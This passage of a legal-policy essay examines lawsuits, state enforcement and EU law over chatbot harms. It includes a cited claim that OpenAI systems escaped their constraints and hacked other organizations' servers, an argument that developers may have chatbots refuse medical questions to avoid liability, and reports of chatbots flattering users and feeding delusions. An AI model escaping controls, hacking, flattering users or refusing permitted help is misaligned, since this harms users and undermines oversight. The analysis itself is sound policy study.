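SB 243 also leaves out most of the harms in the earlier examples. The wrong answer Ruth got about her medicines does not break any of its rules, and the law requires a procedure only for suicide and self-harm, not for delusions like Leah's. Both women would have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence, which SB 243 leaves intact.

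Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in 2027 and let users sue. Oregon's resembles California's and also provides $1,000 per violation. Washington's works through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets private plaintiffs sue only for injury to their "business or property." Washington's highest court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this phrase does not cover personal injuries. A Washington user could perhaps recover a subscription fee under the Act, but not damages for a psychotic episode. In 2025, New York instead left enforcement of its law on AI companions to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

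California's Unfair Competition Law is also the basis for the four nonprofits' suit against five AI developers. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court let a doctors' group meet this requirement by pointing to staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court said in the mifepristone case that an organization cannot create standing through its own spending. A charity that has diverted staff to deal with chatbot harms therefore has a better chance of establishing standing in a California court than in a federal one.

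### Why an attorney general does not need a personal injury

An attorney general who enforces a state's laws sues on behalf of the state. In *Vermont Agency*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognized that a government suffers an injury to its sovereignty when someone breaks its laws. In state court, an attorney general usually needs only a statute that authorizes the suit. Florida's attorney general, for example, may enforce the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act after investigating and deciding that a suit would serve the public interest.

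The attorney general still has to prove a violation. Under most consumer protection laws, proving deception requires evidence that a company's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The state does not have to identify a particular parent who relied on an advertisement or a child who was hurt.

A claim that a company acted unfairly usually requires substantial harm to consumers, but the state can add up the harm across consumers. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness explains that a practice can qualify if it "does a small harm to a large number of people," or if it creates a significant risk of concrete harm. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. A chatbot fault that puts 100 out of ten million users in hospital could meet the FTC's standard even though no user could show a substantial personal risk in advance. However,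 the policy statement says that distress will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters, and caused addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. Some of the complaint's ten counts use the deceptive-practices law, and others allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

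Florida wants a court order barring misleading safety claims and the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the deceptive-practices law. The state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, whether or not any child had become ill.

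The other counts are less certain. Negligence and product liability normally compensate the person who was hurt, but Florida is claiming damages for harm to the state and its citizens generally. To win them, it would have to show what harm ChatGPT caused, so it would face the same causation problems as private plaintiffs. Public nuisance suits over harmful products have a mixed record. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of legal opioids.

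OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported that the attorney general asked to have it sent back. One of Florida's claims treats violations of a federal children's privacy law as unfair practices under state law. In September, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the judge found this did not give the federal court jurisdiction. The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether anyone had been injured.

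On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

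Tamlyn Hunt had asked a federal judge in Hawaii for a similar order and lost because he could not show that AI threatened him more than anybody else. Florida does not have that problem, but it still has to persuade a judge that it is likely to win and that consumer protection law allows a court to restrict how a company develops models it has not yet released.

### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that long passages of the complaints are identical because the states coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers. All eight mainly argue that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

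The examples of harm range from suicide and dangerous medical advice to poor tax advice and weaker critical thinking. A private plaintiff would find it very hard to sue over weaker critical thinking, but the states can use it as evidence that OpenAI misled customers about what ChatGPT would do for them. Montana adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

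The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, require stronger protection for users, and impose penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. They are seeking up to $50,000 per violation and the deletion of user data, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it would work with the states on industry-wide rules.

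These cases are at an early stage. Courts in nine states, including Florida, have similar claims before them and may disagree. A penalty in one state would not bind the others, but OpenAI might find it easier to change ChatGPT everywhere than to run nine versions.

People whom ChatGPT harmed may receive little from these suits, because civil penalties normally go to the state. An attorney general can also settle for less than a victim would accept, or drop a case after an election. But an elected official who chooses which violations to pursue is much closer to what Kavanaugh wanted in *TransUnion* than a private lawyer representing uninjured people, although Kavanaugh was discussing the federal executive.

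### Compensation for fear in the European Union

European courts, which do not apply Article III, can compensate people under privacy law for some harms that American federal courts reject. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because an organization violated the regulation to compensation. Non-material damage includes distress and other non-financial harms.

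Under the GDPR, a person seeking compensation must prove damage and show that a breach of the regulation caused it, but the damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness. The EU Court of Justice set out this rule in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political preferences from their addresses and other characteristics. It linked one man to a party he disliked, which offended him, but it had not passed the prediction to anyone. His position resembled that of the 6,332 people who could not sue TransUnion for damages in US federal court because the company had not sent their false terrorist alerts to third parties.

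Later that year, the court decided *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), in which hackers had published data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a person's fear that somebody might misuse their data can itself be damage, but national judges must check that the fear is well founded. A few weeks later, in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the court held that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify compensation. In that case, a German electronics store had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it.

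The European court has set no minimum probability, whereas Judge Richardson applied a minimum of 33% in *Holmes*. The European court asks whether the claimant's fear is real and well founded, so the theft of the same record can support a claim in Bulgaria but not in Virginia.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data, even briefly, is damage in itself. The case arose after strangers entered random phone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding feature and collected the matching profiles. In 2021 somebody published the data from about 533 million users. The user who sued did not have to prove that anyone had misused his data, or that he was afraid. The judges suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for the loss of control alone.

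That is a small sum for one person, but about six million of the users were in Germany. If all of them claimed €100, Facebook's parent company, Meta, would owe €600 million. Most people will not sue for €100, so the actual cost depends heavily on whether consumer groups can bring the claims collectively.

### Unopened letters in England

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the administrator of a police pension scheme had posted officers' annual statements to out-of-date addresses. The statements included dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. More than 400 current and former officers sued, but a High Court judge let only 14 continue, because the others had no real evidence that anyone had opened their letters.

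The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that sending the letters to the wrong addresses could break data protection law even if nobody read them. It also followed the EU Court of Justice in holding that claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The officers still had to show that their fear of misuse was reasonable, and the court sent the cases back for a judge to consider that question. Unlike the insulting letter in Kavanaugh's desk drawer, the English letters were sent, but somebody who never learned what was in them could hardly have misused them. The officers' claims therefore depend on what they reasonably feared at the time.

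English law is less helpful to very large groups. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner tried to sue on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The UK Supreme Court blocked the claim because each user would have to prove some damage. The case concerned an older statute, but it still makes lawyers cautious about suing on behalf of millions of people.

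### What privacy law does for chatbot users

The European cases would help people whose chatbot conversations leak. A user who had told a chatbot about her depression could seek compensation for a reasonable fear that her employer would see the conversation, even if nobody had yet misused it.

They may also help people about whom a chatbot makes false claims, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering his children. noyb asked the authority to act against OpenAI, but the reasoning in *Österreichische Post* suggests that a person in Holmen's position could also seek compensation for distress if he proved that OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

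Most harmful conversations do not involve such a breach, so the people harmed cannot rely on the GDPR's generous approach to damage. Ruth's chatbot was wrong about two medicines, not about her personal data. A chatbot that flatters a user or encourages a delusion may still handle the user's data lawfully.

### Psychological injury from defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers more of these harms. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

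The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health." Its preamble describes this as damage that a medical professional has certified, that affects a person's general health and that could require treatment. Leah's psychotic disorder should qualify. Owen's panic attacks might too if a doctor diagnosed a panic disorder. Carl, who was frightened but never saw a doctor, would probably recover nothing, and Joan has no damage. The directive also does not cover compensation for a raised risk.

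Under the GDPR, a German user may receive €100 because a company briefly lost control of her phone number, while under the directive, a user whom a chatbot frightened for two months may get nothing without a diagnosis. The results differ because the GDPR protects control over personal data, whereas the directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries without proof of fault, which gave lawmakers more reason to limit which injuries count.

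The directive does make causation easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, and the developer can then try to disprove it. The presumption might not help the 130 people in the earlier psychosis example, since each had only a 23% chance of being ill because of the chatbot.

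The directive also gives people more time to sue when an injury is slow to appear, extending the usual cutoff from ten years after the product reached the market to 25. Owen could still sue under the directive if his doctor found kidney damage in the eleventh year, whereas a ten-year cutoff in an American state might stop him.

Ruth has the clearest physical injury, but even she could face an argument about whether the product was defective. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. As in an American court, Ruth would have to blame the software's design, not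 the sentence she read. That argument seems stronger against a chatbot than against a newspaper, because the software generates a new answer for each user, but no European court has ruled on it under the directive yet.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue careless developers, but withdrew it in 2025. People like Carl, whose distress is real but undiagnosed, must therefore rely on national negligence law.

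## What would lawsuits need to do to correct model behaviour?

Ruth's lawsuit can compensate her, but it will make the chatbot safer for the next person who asks about the same two medicines only if it changes what the developer does. A court can sometimes order a change directly, but economists put more weight on damages, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it.

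The economist Steven Shavell (2008) expresses this as a formula in *Liability for Accidents*. A company spends x on precautions, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. This probability falls as x rises. The total cost to society is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)h. If the company must pay h after every accident, its expected cost is the same, so the level of precaution that minimizes the company's cost also minimizes society's.

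Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. This gives it a reason to take the right amount of care, if the court sets the right standard. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how widely it offers a risky product. Courts also have trouble judging whether a company did enough research and development, which for an AI developer could include looking for safer ways to train its next model.

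Liability matters less when customers understand how risky a product is, because they will pay less for a riskier one. But chatbot users can rarely tell how often a model is wrong about medicines, and many enjoy being flattered.

### A harm worth $110 million

Suppose a faulty model causes 50 severe injuries at $2 million each and minor distress to 100,000 people at $100 each. The injuries come to $100 million and the distress to $10 million. The developer could prevent all of it with a $40 million fix. If it expects to pay the full $110 million, it will make the fix and save $70 million. If it expects only 10 of the severely injured people to win their cases, it would pay $20 million, half the cost of the fix. This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and any concern the managers have for their users, which might change the decision.

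Standing rules would keep many of the distress claims out of federal court, and few people would sue over $100 anyway. But they would block hardly any of the severe injury claims. If all 50 severely injured people recovered in full, the developer would owe $100 million and would make the fix even if nobody received anything for distress. The incentive fails in this example because 40 of the severe cases never succeed, mostly for reasons other than standing, such as missed deadlines or lack of proof that the chatbot caused the injury.

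Standing matters much more when most of the harm is diffuse. If the model instead caused five severe injuries and distressed a million people, the total would still be $110 million, but distress would account for $100 million of it. Even if all five injured people won, the developer would pay only $10 million and would not fix the fault. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions about AI, found that standing and arbitration often ended cases before anyone litigated the harm.

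### Multiplying the damages

Courts could make up for the missing cases by awarding higher damages in the ones that succeed. If a company pays for a harm h only with probability q, Shavell's remedy is to raise damages from h to h/q. The developer in the first example pays for $20 million of its $110 million in harm, so q is about 18% and the multiplier is 5.5. Each of the 10 successful plaintiffs would receive $11 million instead of $2 million. The developer would then expect to pay $110 million and would make the fix. Any multiplier above 2 would make this fix worthwhile, but the full 5.5 does so for every fix that costs less than the harm it prevents.

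When American courts award more than a plaintiff lost, they usually do so through punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Current law puts more emphasis on how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. Their argument therefore supports punitive damages against a developer that was merely careless but whose victims seldom sue, though courts would be unlikely to award them.

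The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use them to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A multiplier of 5.5 would make the developer pay for 40 other severe injuries and 100,000 cases of distress, which is very close to what the Court prohibited. The Court had also suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that when ordinary damages are substantial, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the ordinary damages. Under that limit, the 10 plaintiffs would receive at most $40 million in total, which is twice their ordinary damages and exactly the cost of the fix.

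A wrong multiplier can also make the developer pay too much. If the jury multiplies each award by 5.5 and 40 injured people win instead of 10, the developer pays $440 million for $110 million of harm. Larger awards would attract more suits, since a lawyer who turned down a $2 million case might accept an $11 million one. The jury would also have to estimate how many victims never sued, and for most chatbot harms nobody knows that number.

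### From a harmful reply to a safer model

Before a court awards damages, somebody has to notice the harm, file a suit, survive a motion to dismiss, obtain the evidence and win. If 72.5% of cases pass each stage, only about 10 of every 50 lead to damages.

Someone like Ruth, who remembers asking about her medicines, can notice the harm most easily. A person with a delusion may be the last to suspect the chatbot, and people who gradually become lonelier may never suspect it. Lawyers therefore hear mostly about sudden and dramatic injuries. A developer that learned about its model's faults only from lawsuits would get a misleading idea of which faults do the most harm.

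Suing is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that the cost of proving individual cases means the law is systematically underenforced against companies that sell AI legal services, and these companies also limit their liability by contract. Because so few people can afford to sue alone, a small number of lawyers can influence which faults the courts consider. Bernard and Hendrix report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, having already filed a dozen. The California courts are handling many of these cases together, which should help the plaintiffs share evidence.

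The developer will then ask the judge to dismiss the case. Besides challenging standing, it may rely on the First Amendment or on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that social media companies used to defeat suits on these grounds, but that judges now let more of them proceed. Getting past this stage can still take years. Raw Story and AlterNet needed almost three years and an appeal to establish that they could sue OpenAI. Lawyers also rewrite their complaints to avoid dismissal. Ruth's lawyers might focus on a missing warning, because a court could more easily treat a missing warning as a product defect than a false sentence about two pills. If they won, the developer might add the warning without correcting the false answer.

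Once the case continues, Ruth's lawyers can demand the developer's records. The chat log shows what the model wrote but not why. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model adjusts toward whatever scores well. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that the risks of this method come from how designers define the task. If the scoring favors confident answers, for example, the model may be confidently wrong about hundreds of medicines, and Ruth's log would show only one case. The paper calls for developers to document what each system optimizes and why, partly so that people can challenge those choices in court. Without such a record, experts would have to infer from the model itself why it answered as it did. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy,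 2023) warns that the techniques for explaining a model's output can mislead people and may disagree with one another.

Many cases that get this far settle, and the evidence may then stay confidential, so other developers learn little from them. If a case goes to trial, the jury may divide the blame in a way that weakens the developer's incentive to correct the model. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted some of the blame from the company that deployed an AI system to the person who used it. Suppose a user and a developer, both careless, cause a stranger a $2 million injury. If the jury assigns 60% of the blame to the user, who has no savings, and each defendant owes only its own share, the stranger collects only $800,000, all from the developer. The study recommends joint and several liability, which would let the stranger collect the full $2 million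 from the developer.

Finally, the developer has to change the model. It could quickly block the answer Ruth received, but the model might make the same kind of mistake about other medicines. Retraining could address the wider fault, though it takes longer and can introduce new faults. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that a model can produce harmful text even if it never trained on any particular harmful document, so there may be no obvious document to remove. They describe ways to reduce the risk but no easy or perfect fix.

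By this time the developer may have withdrawn the model. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), published in July, describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder over GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. An order to make GPT-4o safer would do little for people who use ChatGPT now.

Damages can work despite the delay, because a developer that expects to pay for its current model's faults has a reason to fix them now, even if the verdict comes after the model is retired. The delay does weaken this incentive, since at an interest rate of 10%, $20 million payable in five years costs a company only about $12.4 million today. A late verdict is also a poor guide to building the next model, which may have different faults.

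Courts can react much faster when the harm happens in their own proceedings. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes how courts responded when lawyers filed briefs citing cases that AI tools had invented. A New York judge ordered the lawyers to produce the cited opinions, and a California judge struck the false briefs from the record. But these orders applied only to the lawyers who had used the tools and did not require the developers to change anything.

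### Whether money is enough

Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, including tobacco settlements and federal orders against technology companies. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to make chatbots much safer, partly because rich companies can easily pay them. For example, in 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, which is less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Several of the paper's authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies.

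Under Shavell's theory, however, a company's wealth should not matter much. A very rich developer would still rather spend $40 million than pay $110 million. Damages fail to deter when they are smaller than the cost of changing the product, which is most likely when the harmful feature also makes the product profitable. This was true of nicotine in cigarettes and may be true of a companion chatbot that keeps its users by making them dependent. A wrong answer about medicines earns the developer nothing, so damages have a better chance of preventing it.

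Court orders may be necessary for harms that are profitable. Chapman and colleagues recommend banning particular design features and appointing an outside monitor with the power to audit the company. They also recommend "universal-holdout" experiments, in which a company withholds its product changes from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Such an experiment could detect a small average increase in loneliness that no individual user could prove.

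### When liability makes developers too cautious

Letting more people sue could also lead developers to spend too much on preventing harm. Suppose a statute gave each of the 100,000 mildly distressed users $1,000. They would collect $100 million for $10 million of harm. If the 50 severely injured people also recovered in full, the developer would owe $200 million in total and would have reason to spend almost that much to prevent $110 million of harm.

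A developer's cheapest way to avoid liability may be to have its chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicines put 100 people in hospital each year and keep 300 others out. The developer may have to pay damages for the 100 but receives nothing for the 300. If the chatbot refuses all such questions, the developer avoids the lawsuits, and 200 more people end up in hospital each year. The people turned away would struggle to sue, because American law seldom holds anyone liable for declining to give advice.

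Shavell explains that a company may take excessive care to protect itself when courts might misjudge how careful it was. Making companies pay for harm they did not cause can also drive useful products off the market. Henderson and colleagues therefore warn against broad liability for AI developers, though they also oppose blanket immunity. They want the law to encourage specific technical improvements that make models more trustworthy.

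The danger of excessive caution is a good reason to keep damages close to the actual harm. It is a weaker argument for strict standing rules, because those rules depend on the kind of injury, not on whether the developer could have prevented it cheaply. A federal court may dismiss claims from a million distressed users even if preventing their distress would have cost the developer ten dollars.

### Regulation, incident reports and insurance

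*The Role of Operational Data in Tech Platform Liability Suits* (Hinton, Javed and Sappenfield, 2026) says litigation has become "a de facto substitute" for regulating large technology platforms in the United States. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four conditions that favour liability over regulation: companies understand the risks better than regulators do, they can afford to pay for the harm, victims are likely to sue, and running the courts costs less than running an agency.

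The case for using liability rather than regulation is mixed for chatbots. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. The largest developers can also afford to pay damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, although a start-up might go bankrupt after one large verdict. Liability is often cheaper to administer as well. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that regulators ordinarily have to check compliance whether or not anyone has been hurt, whereas courts get involved only after a harm. But many victims of chatbots will never sue, which strongly favors regulation for diffuse harms.

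A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the federal consumer finance agency said that a lender could not avoid this requirement by claiming its algorithm was too complicated to understand. O'Shaughnessy finds that these rules strongly influenced how lenders use algorithms and may have led them to prefer models they can explain. Such rules can affect the choice of model before anyone is refused a loan, which a suit for damages can do only indirectly. An agency could require a developer to test its chatbot on thousands of pairs of medicines before release. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law asked the Food and Drug Administration to regulate health chatbots as medical devices, according to its *Ensuring AI Safety*.

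Regulators can also choose the wrong rule, and technology may change faster than they can rewrite it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both lawsuits and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and some companies escape suits or cannot pay.

Incident reporting would get information to a developer faster than a lawsuit. If 20 hospitals reported internal bleeding after patients took the same pair of medicines on a chatbot's advice, the developer could investigate within days. No patient would have to prove standing, negligence or even causation. But doctors would have to ask patients about chatbots, and would sometimes blame a chatbot for an illness it did not cause. A report also costs the developer nothing, so it might ignore one unless a regulator or a court could act on it.

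A developer with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier companies more, inspecting their safety practices, making them pay part of each claim, or refusing to cover them. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes insurers introducing policies specifically for AI, but warns that insurance may encourage carelessness unless liability depends on whether companies have verified their safeguards.

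Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes and much less for small, frequent harms from products. Existing policies probably already cover most small AI accidents, though insurers are starting to exclude them. Premiums also depend on the lawsuits an insurer expects to cover. An insurer that expected 10 successful claims of $2 million each would charge the developer a little over $20 million, and it would have no more reason than the developer to insist on a $40 million fix.

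## Have lawsuits changed how chatbots behave?

Character.AI and OpenAI have both added protections for teenagers and people in crisis since families began suing them, sometimes within days of a new suit. They made almost all of these changes without a court order, and journalists, regulators and legislators were also pressing for similar protections. The lawsuits probably sped up the changes, but nobody has measured by how much.

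### What federal opinions leave out

For *Visible to the Court*, a study of court decisions about AI, Julie Yu and colleagues at the University of Washington searched a government database for federal opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. The team worked out its categories by hand on small batches and then had GPT-5 label the rest. When two people checked 50 of the labels, agreement on the topic was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

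Of the 559 opinions, the largest group, 217, concerned people using AI in court, for example by filing documents that a chatbot had written. Another 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection (7.7%), and 38 harmful conduct such as negligence (6.8%). The paper's summary gives the last two percentages as 9.17% and 8.10%, but those are shares of 469 opinions, not all 559. The 38 also include cases that don't involve chatbots, such as one about a railroad that used AI to monitor its tracks.

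The researchers compared the opinions with about 990 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse. Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents. This category would probably include the wrong answer Ruth got about her medicines. Disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale made up another 8.5%. Neither category had a clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination accounted for 15% of incidents and 4% of opinions.

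Some of this gap comes from the method. The database groups incidents by what went wrong, while the opinions are categorized by the law the plaintiff relied on, and a single person matched the two sets of categories. The database also depends heavily on press reports, so it is not a reliable count of harm. But the paper's explanation is plausible. People hurt by an AI product often sue over how the developer collected data or advertised, because the law on those subjects is clearer or provides fixed damages. A developer can respond to such a suit by rewriting its disclosures without changing the model.

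Written federal opinions are also a poor record of what lawsuits achieve. If a company settles or changes its product before the judge rules, there may be no opinion to count. State cases are missing too, and most recent chatbot suits are in state courts. Of the 13 complaints against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix list from October 13 and 14, 2026, 12 were filed in state courts. Even a published opinion may not discuss the harm. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks and their families claimed that Facebook's algorithm had recommended terrorist content. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit, so it did not consider whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

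### Character.AI's changes

The company's own announcements are more informative. The table sets Character.AI's main changes beside the events around them.

| Date | Suits and outside pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over her son's death | Announces stricter content limits for minors, a notice after an hour of use and clearer reminders that characters are not real people |
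| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls, which begin in March 2025 with weekly reports to parents |
| May to October 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed, more families sue, the FTC opens an inquiry and California enacts SB 243 | Announces on October 29 that it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 |

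No court ordered these changes. The first two sets came before Conway's ruling, which only allowed Garcia's suit to continue. Some of the work must have started before the suits that seemed to prompt it. Character.AI announced the teenage model three days after the Texas families sued, which is too little time to train and test one. When Garcia sued, the company said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline if they typed certain phrases. A lawsuit can affect when a company announces a change as well as whether it makes one.

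The ban on open-ended chat was a much bigger step because it removed the main product from a whole group of users. Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and regulators' questions and did not mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has obvious reasons not to credit the people suing it. The regulators' interest also came partly from the suits. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that several states began investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful-death suit. Garcia's case may therefore have influenced the company more by alerting officials than by threatening it with damages.

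### Settlements without a ruling

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. The Florida filing, quoted in Dawn, describes a "mediated settlement in principle." The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies had not disclosed the details, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A mid-April status report in the Colorado case still referred to an agreement in principle, as quoted in Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026).

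The filings do not show how much the families received or whether Character.AI promised to change anything. The company had set the deadline for its ban on open-ended chat for minors six weeks before the settlement, so the ban was not one of the settlement's terms. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the families' law firm said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. Because the two sides issued the statement together at the end of a lawsuit, it is weak evidence that the product had become safe.

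Calvert also notes that the settlements leave the main legal questions open, including whether a chatbot is a product, how to prove that it caused a suicide and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes. Developers would have learned more about what they might owe if an appeals court had ruled on any of these. Without a ruling, the next family will have to argue the same points from the beginning. Still, the families had good reasons to settle, since they might have lost on appeal and a trial would have made more of their children's messages public.

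### Promises that a buyer could drop

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also reports a mixture of causes. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasizes how much cash the business was losing. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but the company might well have failed without them.

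Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. In November, Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' personal data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general then opposed the sale (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The sale would include private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

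The company announced the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, on December 2. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million and describes the new owner as committed to keeping the platform's safety standards. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash portion and reports that the states were still resisting ahead of a December court hearing. California's SB 243 would bind the new owner in that state, but it does not ban children from open-ended chat, so the platform's own ban depends largely on the buyer's goodwill.

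Disney is paying another $20 million for a license and other assets, so the two sales should raise about $45 million in cash. At $2 million for each severe injury, the figure in the earlier example, the company could compensate at most 22 people, even if it owed nothing to anyone else. The threat of further damages does little to deter a company in that position.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI is much richer, and it has made more changes.

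| Date | Suits and outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Users complain that a new version of GPT-4o flatters them | Withdraws the update within days |
| Early August 2025 | News reports describe delusions among heavy users | Adds reminders to take a break |
| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | Acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and says it is planning parental controls |
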